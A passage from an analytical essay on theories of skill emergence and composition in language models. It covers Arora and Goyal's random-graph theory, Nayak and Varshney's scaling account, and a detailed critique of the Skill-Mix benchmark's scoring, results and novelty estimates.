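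Compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade room for more concepts against more text to learn them from. A small model with plenty of text learns all of the few concepts it has room for, while a large model with little text stays below the learning threshold and learns almost nothing. An intermediate size maximises the number of concepts learned.

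Nayak and Varshney use this to derive the Chinchilla rule that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. If the number of texts grew more slowly than the number of concepts, the texts per concept would eventually drop below the threshold and learning would fail. If the number of texts grew faster, the model would learn nearly all its concepts and have more text than it needed. The developer could then enlarge the model by 10 per cent and divide the amount of text by 1.1, and the model would still learn almost all of the larger set of concepts. Neither plan is optimal, so the ratio of texts to concepts must settle at a constant.

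This is an advance on the two earlier theories, which assumed a scaling law or left out model size, but the argument does not determine the ratio of tokens to parameters. Nayak and Varshney used 200,000 parameters per concept, 800,000 tokens per text and six concepts per text to place their curves near Chinchilla's published figures. At six concepts per text, the equation from the previous model gives a threshold of about 4.5 texts per concept. With the other two values, that works out to 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20. Other values would give a different ratio. A text of 800,000 tokens is also longer than most novels, whereas Arora and Goyal's text pieces are at most a few pages long.

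Nayak and Varshney's theory fits a smooth fall in loss better than Liao and colleagues' model does. If the developer keeps parameters and text in balance as the compute budget grows, the language model stays near the learning threshold instead of crossing it in one leap. In their formulas for finite numbers of concepts, a small and gradually changing share of the concepts remains unlearned. Nayak and Varshney use this share to derive a lower limit on the excess entropy and compare it with the published Chinchilla curve. The measured excess lies above their limit, and they suggest that either the limit is too loose or better architectures could reduce the excess. A lower limit that falls gradually is compatible with a smooth loss but doesn't prove that the loss is smooth.

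### How skills emerge from concepts

In Nayak and Varshney's model, emergence happens in the links between skills. They arrange skills in levels, and a skill at one level requires several prerequisites from the level below. Two skills at the same level are linked if enough different pairs of their concepts appear together in the training texts and the language model has all the prerequisites for both. More advanced skills need more pairs. In their example with 100 levels, the number rises from about one pair at the bottom to about 1,100 at the top.

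The theory also assumes that links work in chains. If a model can combine irony with arithmetic, and arithmetic with pronoun resolution, it can combine irony with pronoun resolution even if no training text needed both. The model can then combine any two skills in the same giant component. The jump in ability depends on this assumption, because without it a giant component in the graph would not imply that the model can combine all the skills in it.

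Let d be the average number of links per skill and γ the share of skills in the giant component. A skill is outside the component if none of its links leads into it, which has probability e^(−dγ). So

γ = 1 − exp(−dγ)

Zero is the only solution unless d is greater than 1, when a positive solution also appears. A task that needs m skills from one level succeeds if all m are in the component, and the probability of this is γ^m. The table gives values for m = 5.

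| Links per skill, d | Skills in the giant component | Success with five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

More training text steadily adds links, but the component starts to grow only after d passes 1, so smooth progress in learning concepts can lead to an abrupt change in what the model can do. The change is still gentler than the collapse in Liao and colleagues' model, because γ grows from zero without skipping any values.

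Part of the steepness in the last column comes from requiring five skills at once, which multiplies their probabilities, as all-or-nothing scoring does. Prerequisites have the same effect. At level 64 of Nayak and Varshney's example, each skill has six prerequisites, so a link between two skills requires twelve. If 80 per cent of the skills one level down are in the giant component, the probability that all twelve are in it is 7 per cent; at 95 per cent, it is 54 per cent. A partial-credit score could therefore smooth out some of the predicted jump, but the threshold at d = 1 would remain under any scoring.

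### Plateaus

Measured accuracy often rises, flattens and then rises again. Nayak and Varshney explain these plateaus by the mix of skill levels in a test. If all the questions need skills from the same level, accuracy rises in one step when that level's giant component forms. If the questions are spread over neighbouring levels, the many steps average out to a smooth rise. If the questions fall into separate groups of levels, accuracy rises once for each group and stays flat in between.

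In one of Nayak and Varshney's examples, 40 per cent of questions need skills from around level 20, another 40 per cent from around level 60 and 20 per cent from around level 95. As the model grows, its accuracy levels off at about 0.4, then at about 0.8, and finally approaches 1. They conclude that a plateau may be a sign of further emergence at larger scales.

The conclusion holds only if harder questions remain and a larger model could answer them. Test scores can also level off because some questions are faulty or ambiguous, or because the corpus contains nothing that would teach the missing skills. Nobody has an independent measure of a question's skill level, so one can choose a mixture of levels afterward to match almost any rising curve. To test the explanation, researchers would have to assign levels to questions before training and then predict where the plateaus will fall.

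Nayak and Varshney did not train language models to test their account. They compared the compute-optimal rule and the limit on excess entropy with published Chinchilla results. The curves for emergence and plateaus come from numerical examples. Their model ignores training time, so it does not cover abilities that appear suddenly during a single training run.

### When a model has more time to think

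All these models treat ability as fixed by training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) considers the computation a language model uses after training, when it answers a question. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought. The theory represents each step as a move on the graph of learned skills, a process called directed stochastic skill search.

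A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the model must pick the next skill it needs from M relevant ones and then apply it correctly. It picks the right one with probability δ + (1 − δ)/M, where δ measures its sense of direction, from 0 (it picks at random) to 1 (it always picks correctly). Multiplying this probability by that of applying the skill correctly gives r, the chance of progress at each step. A failed step takes time but does not undo earlier progress.

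The model solves the task within T steps if at least m of them succeed. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, shown here for a task with five skills.

| Steps allowed | Success if r = 0.8 | Success if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With exactly five steps, every step must succeed, so the probability of success is r^5, as in all-or-nothing scoring. Additional steps let the model recover from failures. The weaker model seems unable to do the task in ten steps but almost always succeeds in fifty, although its parameters and training loss are the same in both cases. A researcher who saw only short answers could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill, when it only needed more steps.

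The model can also explore several branches at once and keep the best. With r = 0.2, making four attempts at each step instead of one raises the chance of progress to 0.59. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that, for a given amount of compute, branching works better when r is very low and a single chain works better when r is close to 1. Their calculation assumes that a checker always recognises the best branch and that the model never loses track of what it has already worked out, even in a long chain.

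Ellis-Mohr and colleagues revised the 2024 model to connect this search with training. The older version sometimes predicted, contrary to experimental results, that moving away from the Chinchilla-optimal balance of data and parameters would improve accuracy. The error came from the rule that linked skills when they appeared together in training texts. In the revised version, a language model acquires a skill once it has learned enough of the associated concepts, and two skills can be linked even if they never appeared together. The language model may also replace an advanced skill with a longer series of simpler ones, which can help when it has time for more steps.

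A second version uses the Chinchilla formula for loss, which assumes that loss falls smoothly. An S-shaped curve then converts the loss into a probability of success at each step. Any steep rise in ability comes from that curve and from the need for several successes. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues adopt the curve because researchers use similar ones to forecast test scores. They did not derive it from how models learn. This version therefore shows that ability can rise steeply while loss falls smoothly, but it doesn't explain why the steep rise occurs at a particular loss.

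To compare the theory with trained models, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues checked simulations against published results for two early reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary school students. In both the simulations and the published results, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of compute. However, the researchers chose the simulation's parameters to give plausible values, relied on outside estimates of the models' training compute, and did not measure individual skills. The improvement was also gradual, so the match supports averaging over tasks of different difficulty more than it supports a threshold in any single skill.

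## Does the theory explain combinations that never occurred in training?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that babies hear too little speech to learn a language from it, a shortage he called the "poverty of the stimulus". He concluded that people are born with a universal grammar. Arora and Goyal see a similar puzzle in language models. A model's parameters start as random numbers, so it has no inborn grammar, and its training corpus is too small to contain most combinations of skills. If the model can handle even a tenth of all combinations, these must include many that never appeared in training.

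In Arora and Goyal's example, a small model trained on 10^10 tokens, roughly the amount used for models like GPT-2, is good at single skills. A larger model trained on 10^13 tokens should be good at most combinations of eight. They assume 10,000 skills, which allow 10^32 ordered combinations of eight, so the larger model's corpus could have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

### Counting the unseen combinations

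The comparison of 10^13 with 10^32 needs some correction, because the first is a number of tokens and the second is a number of ordered lists of eight skills. Order does not matter, so there are about 2.5 × 10^27 sets of eight. If the corpus consists of 500-token passages that each need eight skills, it has 20 billion passages and covers at most one set in 10^17. Even if every passage needed a hundred skills, and so contained 186 billion sets of eight, the corpus would cover fewer than one set in 600,000.

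The corpus would still lack most combinations if some skills were much more common than others. Suppose that 1,000 equally common skills account for 80 per cent of all uses. A new passage that needs eight of these skills has less than one chance in a billion of repeating a set from the corpus. If the model is competent at most combinations of eight skills, it is therefore competent at combinations that were absent from its training data.

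Smaller combinations are a different matter. The table uses the same corpus, with eight skills per passage and all skills equally common.

| Skills combined | Possible sets | Average appearances of each set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 11,000 |
| 3 | 170 billion | 7 |
| 4 | 420 trillion | 0.003 |
| 8 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^−18 |

An unseen set of eight skills contains 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. The model has seen each pair thousands of times in training, and nearly all the sets of three at least once. Training therefore provides more relevant practice than the figure of 10^32 suggests. If a comprehension question depends on only two of the eight skills, practice with that pair may be enough to answer it. The theory excludes such cases by definition, because a skill counts as part of a text piece only if a reader must use it to answer the questions, but real questions may not meet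 that standard.

### From three tenfold increases to eight skills

Going from single skills to combinations of eight takes three doublings, so the excess entropy must fall by a factor of eight. By the 2022 Chinchilla formula, a thousandfold increase in training data divides the data term by 6.9, and a thousandfold increase in parameters divides the size term by 10.5. If the smaller model has 500 million parameters, which matches Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, its excess is 1.10 nats. Increasing both parameters and data a thousandfold lowers the excess to 0.14 nats, almost exactly an eighth.

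The example gives no parameter count for the larger model, but by this calculation it needs 500 billion. With a thousand times the data and no more parameters, the excess would fall only by half, to 0.54.

Arora and Goyal's starting assumption, that the smaller model is proficient at single skills, is harder to justify. At an excess of 1.10 nats, the theory allows that model to fail on every text piece, so it guarantees no competence at single skills. Their corollary gives the larger model the same guarantee for combinations of eight skills, so it guarantees no competence there either. Observing that the smaller model is proficient would not be enough, because the corollary extends only the theory's guarantees to combinations.

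The averaging argument from the earlier discussion of combinations gives a better result. If the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption holds with a factor of 1.1, the larger model, with an excess of 0.14, fails on at most about 30 per cent of text pieces. Its average competence at combinations of eight skills is then at least 0.70, or 0.83 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024. Most of those combinations are new to the model, so a weaker version of the example's conclusion still holds.

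Both routes require text pieces that need at least eight skills, because m, the number of skills combined, cannot exceed k, the number of skills a text piece needs. The example does not specify k. If every text piece needed five skills, as Chen and Arora suppose for the councilmen sentence, there would be no text on which to measure competence at combining eight. Text pieces can be several pages long, so eight is not implausible, but nobody has measured how many skills they need.

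### Four kinds of novelty

The combinations in this example are new only because the training sample happened not to include them. A model may have read many ironic passages and many passages with arithmetic but none that needed both, although the process that produced the corpus could have produced one. The theorem covers this kind of novelty because it guarantees competence on most combinations, weighted by frequency, without distinguishing those that occurred in training from those that did not.

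A task is also new if it requires more skills at once than any training text. If the training texts need four skills each, a text that needs eight comes from a different distribution. The lemma for joined texts does not help here, because a model can answer the questions on each part separately. Such a difference in distribution can matter a great deal. For example, Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks usually failed on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

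A skill might also have occurred in training only by itself. For example, a model trained on irony only in texts that required no other skill would have to use it in an argument about physics. Arora and Goyal's graph contains no such skills when k is greater than one, because every text piece that needs a skill also needs k − 1 randomly drawn others. Filtering the training texts to create such a skill makes them differ from the test texts, so the scaling law no longer limits test errors. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues studied this harder case in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* by fine-tuning models on examples of combined skills.

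Finally, the task can change. The theory is about answering questions on an existing text, and a model that can recognise irony in a passage may not be able to write an ironic one. Even answering cloze questions is a small change of task, because ordinary training text contains none, and Arora and Goyal need the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption to account for it. They make no such assumption for writing, and leave text generation and dialogue to future work.

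Arora and Goyal informally tested whether chatbots could combine skills in writing. They asked one for a couple of lines that illustrated pronoun resolution, simple logical reasoning, simple physics and an understanding of sentiment. It wrote about a man named John who felt calm as he watched a sunset, and it listed the setting sun as the physics. This example shows how difficult it can be to decide whether a text uses a skill. When they asked for a version with hip-hop, the chatbot added music and noted that the example "doesn't directly mention physics". Arora and Goyal found that chatbots did worse on such requests when the list included harder or less common skills.

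The theorem covers only the first of these cases, a chance gap in the training sample. Arora and Goyal write that their notion of competence "does not capture out-of-distribution generalization".

### Where the generalisation comes from

A program could store every training passage with the answers to its questions and guess on new ones. It would make no mistakes on the training data but would fail most of the time on new passages, so its error share θ would be high and the theorem would guarantee nothing about it. The random graph does not rule out such a program, but the scaling law does, because the law describes the loss on text the model has not trained on, which is low for large models.

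Low error on new text already implies success on new combinations if new texts usually contain them. Let u be the share of new texts whose combination of skills did not occur in training. Even if all the model's errors fall on those texts, its error rate on them is at most

θ/u

For θ = 0.05, this gives the following minimum success rates.

| Share of new texts with an unseen combination | Minimum success rate on those texts |
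|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0 |

In Arora and Goyal's example, practically every new text uses a combination of skills that never occurred in training, because the skills mix at random and a set of eight almost never repeats. A model that makes mistakes on 5 per cent of new texts must then succeed on about 95 per cent of the new combinations in them. This follows without any random graph theory. The theory therefore assumes that the model generalises to new texts. It uses the graph to turn that assumption into a claim about skills, and its main theorem limits how far the errors can concentrate on a few skills.

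The last row shows how much the argument depends on random mixing. Nobody knows u for a real corpus, but real writers return to the same subjects, so many new texts may need a set of skills that thousands of earlier texts also needed. If only one new text in twenty contained an unseen combination, a model could fail on all of those texts and still have a θ of 0.05.

Arora and Goyal openly present the scaling law as a measure of a powerful inductive bias. They compare it with the second law of thermodynamics, because both describe large-scale behaviour with a few quantities and require no knowledge of the mechanism. They see the theory as mainly useful for showing which phenomena should not be surprising. Competence at new combinations of skills is one of these, since it arises "just as naturally" as competence at single skills.

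This is a reasonable defence of a limited result. If the scaling law and random mixing both hold, success on unseen combinations needs no separate explanation, and that connection was not obvious before 2023. But the theory's only account of how a neural network can use irony and arithmetic together for the first time is that networks make few mistakes on new text, most of which contains new combinations. It does not explain why training produces networks with this property. Arora and Goyal suggest that later work should model the inductive bias in more detail than a scaling law allows, for example by measuring separate laws for mathematics and computer code.

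### The dispute over stochastic parrots

Arora and Goyal take the "stochastic parrots" view to be that everything a model can do was already somewhere in its training corpus. Arora similarly described it in his 2023 talk as the belief that these systems just repeat what they have seen. If that is the claim, competence at combinations missing from the corpus refutes it. Chen and Arora say in one line of their slides that compositional capability implies that language models are not stochastic parrots.

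But *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, using probabilities about how the forms combine but no reference to meaning. Stitching can produce sequences that nobody has written before, so this description already allows for new combinations.

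"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's output expresses no intention to communicate and rests on no model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the model trains only on linguistic form and never shares thoughts with a listener. In its view, people find the output coherent because they interpret any fluent text as if someone meant something by it. Counting the combinations that a model produces but never saw in training cannot answer this argument, although reliable success on them is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models stitch language together "haphazardly".

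Bender, Gebru and colleagues also challenge Arora and Goyal's assumption that a model cannot answer cloze questions without understanding the text. They argue that models do well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, and they cite experiments in which researchers exposed this by removing the cues. If models pass by using cues, a low θ is not evidence of understanding. The theorem cannot settle whether models understand the text, because it depends on this assumption. However, a cue that worked for almost every new combination of skills would be hard to distinguish from a skill.

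Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, said in Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the largest models could not just be mimicking their training data. He reasoned that a model able to combine any four of a thousand skills must be generalising, and he called the ability to put familiar building blocks together in new ways the essence of creativity. He also thought the theory's assumptions were "not crazy by any means". Yasaman Bahri of Google DeepMind, also quoted by Quanta, praised the experiment's automated grading as simple and elegant, a comment on the method that doesn't settle whether models only repeat their training data.

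Hinton relied more on the experiment than on the theorem when he concluded that GPT-4 was more than a parrot. He called the experiment the most rigorous method he had seen for showing this, because GPT-4 had written texts with combinations of skills and topics that almost certainly did not occur in its training data. "Almost certainly" depends on a probability estimate in *Skill-Mix*, and the experiment tested writing, which the theorem does not cover. Hinton wanted an answer because he thought researchers could not agree on the dangers of AI while they disagreed about whether chatbots understand what they say.

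Arora told Quanta Magazine that the work shows nothing about whether what models write is accurate. A text that combines skills in an original way can still be false. *Parrots No More* (2025), Markus' Academy's summary of a conversation with him, states that models combine abstract skills in new ways and show signs of "metacognition", or thinking about thinking.

Bender still used the phrase ten months after Quanta Magazine's article appeared, in the title of a lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* reports her view that such systems put information together by probability and do not reason or create.

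Her co-author Margaret Mitchell argues in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) that people associate fluent language with intelligence and wrongly infer that a fluent model must be intelligent. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she also wrote that models reproduce smaller spans of text as probable continuations of what came before, and are not designed to play back text verbatim. On this account, a whole text with a new combination of skills is not a counterexample to the stochastic parrot metaphor.

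*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, separates at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". It describes some as refuted, such as the claim that a language model is only a table of probabilities for one token following another. Others do not depend on what models can do. For example, if meaning requires a speaker whom society can hold responsible for what is said, no test score could show that a model means anything. According to the essay, the easiest claim to test is that apparent reasoning is brittle and will collapse when the data changes, and recent progress has weakened this claim without refuting it. Arora and Goyal's theorem cannot address this claim, because it applies only when the data stays the same.

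## Can language models combine randomly chosen skills on request?

Later in 2023, Dingli Yu and five colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the informal chatbot requests from the theory paper into a systematic test called Skill-Mix. For each prompt, a program draws m skills and one topic at random. The language model must write a short text about the topic that shows all m skills.

### How the test works

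*Skill-Mix* uses 101 language skills taken from Wikipedia and from textbooks on logic, rhetoric, pragmatics and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think and feel). Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it appears in the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia. The list excludes skills that almost any English text might show by accident, skills that are hard to combine with others, such as situational irony, and a few that even a human grader would struggle to recognise.

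They then picked 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire, that each account for about one word in a million in Google's collection of books. A large model will still have learned about topics this rare, but few passages about any one of them will show a given set of skills. The two lists allow 408 million different prompts at m = 4 and 127 billion at m = 6. The researchers published only ten skills and ten topics, to stop developers from training models on the full lists.

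Each prompt defines every skill and gives an example of it. After the model's first answer, the researchers send a second message instructing it to improve the text and keep it to m − 1 sentences. They tried more than eight wordings of these messages. In an early version of the second message, they instructed the model to shorten its text, and models often did so by dropping some of the skills.

In one example with m = 4, GPT-4 was asked to write about dueling using self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism (applying a rule that is mostly true to a single case) and everyday physics. It wrote a duelist's boast. The duelist uses a metaphor in calling the duel a "dance with steel", and draws on physics in claiming to be as sure of victory as of an object falling to the ground. The syllogism is "I'm inherently nimble, just like most others of my reputation". The duelist shows self-serving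 bias by saying that only an uneven battlefield could bring defeat. The boast was four sentences long, one over the limit, and GPT-4 corrected this when the researchers told it to check its answer.

The researchers also took the test themselves. Each answered six questions at m = 4, and they took more than seven minutes per question on average. In one of their answers, a gardener named Tom waters his cacti every day because water is good for most plants, then blames outside causes when they rot.

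### How the answers are scored

An answer can earn m + 3 points, one for each of the m skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the sentence limit. The answer about dueling would therefore have earned six of seven points before GPT-4 corrected it.

GPT-4 did most of the grading. It awarded each point separately, and a short script added them up because language models of the time often got the sum wrong. The model under test wrote three answers to each prompt. GPT-4 graded each answer three times, and a majority vote decided each point. The full-marks rate is the share of prompts, usually out of 100, for which at least one of the three answers earned every point.

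The full-marks rate counts the best of three answers, so it is higher than the success rate of a single answer. GPT-4's full-marks rate at m = 5 was 36 per cent. If every answer had the same independent chance of success, that rate would imply a 14 per cent chance for each answer. Some prompts are harder than others, so the true average for a single answer lies between 14 and 36 per cent.

### The results of 2023

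The table gives the full-marks rates, as graded by GPT-4, for seven of the ten models tested. The researchers skipped the larger values of m for most models whose rates had already dropped close to zero.

| Model | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.08 | – |
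| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.03 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

GPT-4 did far better than the other models, most of which could rarely combine three skills. The score of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Meta's largest LLaMA-2 chat model, fell from 0.28 with two skills to 0.02 with three.

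Much of GPT-4's decline comes from all-or-nothing scoring. The researchers also recorded the share of requested skills that each answer showed, counting it as zero if the answer lost any of the other three points. For GPT-4's best answers, this share fell only from 0.96 at m = 2 to 0.84 at m = 6. If GPT-4 showed each of six skills independently with probability 0.84, it would show all six with probability 0.35, not far above the observed 0.29. So at m = 6 GPT-4 typically showed about five of the six skills, and its performance did not collapse at any particular m.

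Several models did worse on Skill-Mix than their public leaderboard rankings suggested. Xwin-LM-70B had overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular comparison of chatbots, but was only about as good as GPT-3.5-turbo at combining skills. Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models but had no clear advantage on Skill-Mix. The researchers suspected "cramming", in which developers train a model on material similar to the leaderboard tests at the expense of its general ability. Cramming would fit the results, but so would the simpler explanation that multiple-choice exams and constrained writing require different abilities.

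### Two harsher versions

Models sometimes named a skill without using it. For example, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat wrote "We must discern red herrings from the true path" in an answer on survivalism. A red herring is an irrelevant point that distracts from the question, so a text can mention red herrings without containing one. Under a stricter version of the scoring, a model gets no point for a skill if the skill's name appears in the text.

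The second change removed common skills. The researchers used GPT-4 as a judge to estimate how often each skill occurs in RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens built to reproduce the training data of the first LLaMA models. They found that 17 skills each occurred in at least 5 per cent of passages, and they discarded every prompt that contained any of them. GPT-4's full-marks rates under the three versions were as follows.

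| Scoring | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| No point for a named skill | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Also without common skills | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The ban on skill names hurt the weaker models more. At m = 3, it halved the success rates of GPT-3.5-turbo and Xwin-LM-70B, to 0.10 and 0.11, while GPT-4's fell by only five percentage points. When common skills were also removed, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate dropped to 0.04 at m = 3, and only GPT-4 had any successes at m = 4.

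The lowest figures in the table come from few prompts. The published code for *Skill-Mix* filters out prompts that contain common skills after the run. About 39 per cent of random sets of five skills contain none of the 17 common skills, as do about 32 per cent of sets of six. If the researchers filtered their original 100 prompts, GPT-4's rate of 0.12 with five skills represents about five successes among some 40 prompts, and its rate of 0.08 with six skills represents two or three among some 32.

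The 2024 conference version of *Skill-Mix* reports that GPT-4's full-marks rate at m = 5 was 0.13 on the published subset of ten skills and ten topics, against 0.36 on the full lists. It describes the two sets of results as very close, which is true at m = 2 and m = 3 but not at m = 5. The reported scores at m = 5 are consistent with a sample of only 15 prompts, so chance may account for much of the gap.

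### How reliable are the grades?

To compare GPT-4 with human graders, the researchers had five doctoral students and postdocs grade five of GPT-4's answers at m = 4. Each answer had seven points to award, so each person judged 35 points. The standard deviation of their scores averaged 0.26 per point. The standard deviation of five scores between zero and one is at most about 0.55, so the graders must have disagreed on nearly half of the points or more.

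GPT-4's grades differed from the human average by 0.257 per point, and those of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the other model used as a grader, by 0.268. The researchers concluded that the machines' errors were about as large as a single human's. This comparison slightly favours the machines, because it sets their average difference against the humans' standard deviation, which is normally the larger measure for the same data. Five texts are also too few to show whether GPT-4 errs in a consistent direction. The machine graders were, however, more lenient than the humans about whether an answer made sense, and gave that point to more than 90 per cent of answers.

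These disagreements strongly affect the full-marks rate, because at m = 6 a grader who withholds one of nine points turns a success into a failure. The rates therefore depend on how strict the grader is, and comparisons between models under the same grader are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Even such comparisons are unsafe if the grader favours its own relatives. The next table compares full-marks rates from the two machine graders.

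| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-4 grading, m = 2 | GPT-4 grading, m = 3 | LLaMA-2 grading, m = 2 | LLaMA-2 grading, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

LLaMA-2 gave almost every model higher grades than GPT-4 did, and it favored its own family most. At m = 3, GPT-4 gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct the same rate, while LLaMA-2 gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat twice Mistral's rate. The researchers noticed a weaker bias in the GPT models toward their own family. However, GPT-4's lead does not depend on grading itself. Under LLaMA-2's grading, it ties with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat at m = 2 and comes first at every larger m, with 0.63 at m = 5 against 0.27 for the runner-up. Each of those rates comes from only 30 prompts,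 and GPT-4's apparent improvement from 0.57 at m = 4 to 0.63 at m = 5 gives an idea of how noisy they are.

The wording of the grading prompt also affected the grades. The graders were more lenient when told that a professor had written the answer, so the final prompt attributes every answer to a student. When the prompt didn't define the skills, LLaMA-2 sometimes gave the point for "complex question" to a question that was just complicated. In rhetoric, the term means a question with a hidden assumption, such as "Why are you lying to me?"

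### Did GPT-4 write combinations it had never seen?

The researchers counted a model as going beyond a stochastic parrot if it correctly used a combination of skills and a topic that did not occur together in its training corpus. Nobody outside OpenAI could search GPT-4's corpus to see which combinations it contained, so the researchers estimated how many a corpus of that kind could contain.

Let p_s be the average share of passages that show a given skill, p_t the average share that are about a given topic, and L the number of passages. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the average number of passages that contain a particular set of m skills together with a particular topic is at most

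p_s^m × p_t × L

To estimate the frequencies, the researchers drew three-sentence passages from RedPajama and had GPT-4 judge, 25 times for each passage, whether it showed a randomly chosen skill or topic. With the common skills left out, more than 2,000 samples for skills and 8,000 for topics gave upper limits of p_s = 0.0144 and p_t = 0.0022, each with 95 per cent confidence. A one-billion-token sample of RedPajama contained nearly 39 million sentences, so the whole collection has fewer than 50 billion. The researchers used 50 billion for L, which treats every sentence as the start of a passage.

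For m = 5, the formula gives 0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10, or about 0.07. Adding a sixth skill multiplies this by another 0.0144, giving about 0.001. The corpus can therefore contain at most 7 per cent of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic, and at most 0.1 per cent of those with six skills.

Now suppose the worst, that GPT-4 succeeded on every combination that the corpus contained. With a full-marks rate of F, the share of its successes that used an unseen combination is still at least

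1 − (p_s^m × p_t × L)/F

On the harshest version of the test, GPT-4's success rate F is 0.12 with five skills (m = 5) and 0.08 with six (m = 6). These rates imply that at least 43 per cent of the successes at m = 5 were new, and about 99 per cent of those at m = 6. *Skill-Mix* claims a little less, more than a third at m = 5 and a majority at m = 6. At m = 4 the formula gives 4.7 passages per combination, so it cannot show that any of GPT-4's successes were new.

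The margin at m = 5 is thin. Because p_s is raised to the fifth power, increasing it from 0.0144 to 0.0149 would push the guaranteed share below a third, and at 0.0162 there would be no guarantee. But 0.0144 is an upper limit, and if the true average were 0.010, the estimate would fall from 0.07 to 0.01. The full-marks rate is just as uncertain. Five successes in about 40 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 26 per cent, and 5 per cent would be too low for any guarantee.

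Passage length is also a problem, because the researchers measured p_s on three-sentence passages, while an answer may have four sentences at m = 5 and five at m = 6. Longer passages show more skills. If each skill's frequency rose in proportion to length, the estimate at m = 5 would be 0.29, well above GPT-4's full-marks rate. At m = 6 it would be 0.02, which still leaves a guarantee of about 74 per cent.

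The researchers checked only pairs of skills for independence, because larger sets required too much computation. Skills can be independent in pairs but not in larger groups. If two people each toss a coin, the two results and whether they match are independent in pairs, yet any two of them determine the third. Some skills on the list are also related by definition. The "accident" fallacy, one of the ten skills that the researchers published, means applying a statistical syllogism to an obvious exception, as in the argument that surgeons are criminals because they cut people with knives. A passage with this fallacy will nearly always contain a statistical syllogism. Sets of skills that tend to occur together would be more common in the corpus than the formula allows.

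OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may have been much larger than RedPajama. In his December 2023 talk, Arora based the calculation on about 10 trillion, without giving a unit. If he meant tokens, the corpus would have about eight times as many passages and the estimate at m = 5 would rise to 0.57, so the guarantee would no longer hold. At m = 6 the estimate would be 0.008, and at least 90 per cent of the successes would still be new. But with both the larger corpus and the longer passages, the estimate at m = 6 would rise to about 0.18, and the guarantee would not hold there either.

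The proof that GPT-4 wrote new combinations is fragile, but it probably did write some. If the corpus contained an average of 0.57 passages per combination, at least 43 per cent of combinations would be missing from it, and GPT-4 would have had to succeed almost exclusively on the others to produce nothing new. Writing a fresh text with a combination that once appeared on some web page is also not copying, although the definition counts it as such.

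The estimate is low largely because it includes the topics. Without p_t, the formula gives 31 passages for each set of five skills and 0.45 for each set of six, both above GPT-4's full-marks rates. The calculation therefore supports only the claim that GPT-4 applied sets of skills to topics with which they had never occurred, not that it combined any set of skills for the first time. Arora and Goyal might still consider the combinations new, since they count knowledge about permits as a skill and might count knowledge of a topic as one too. In either case, the parts of these combinations were familiar, since by the same formula RedPajama contains each set of three skills together with a given topic about 330 times.

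### Do the scores support the theory?

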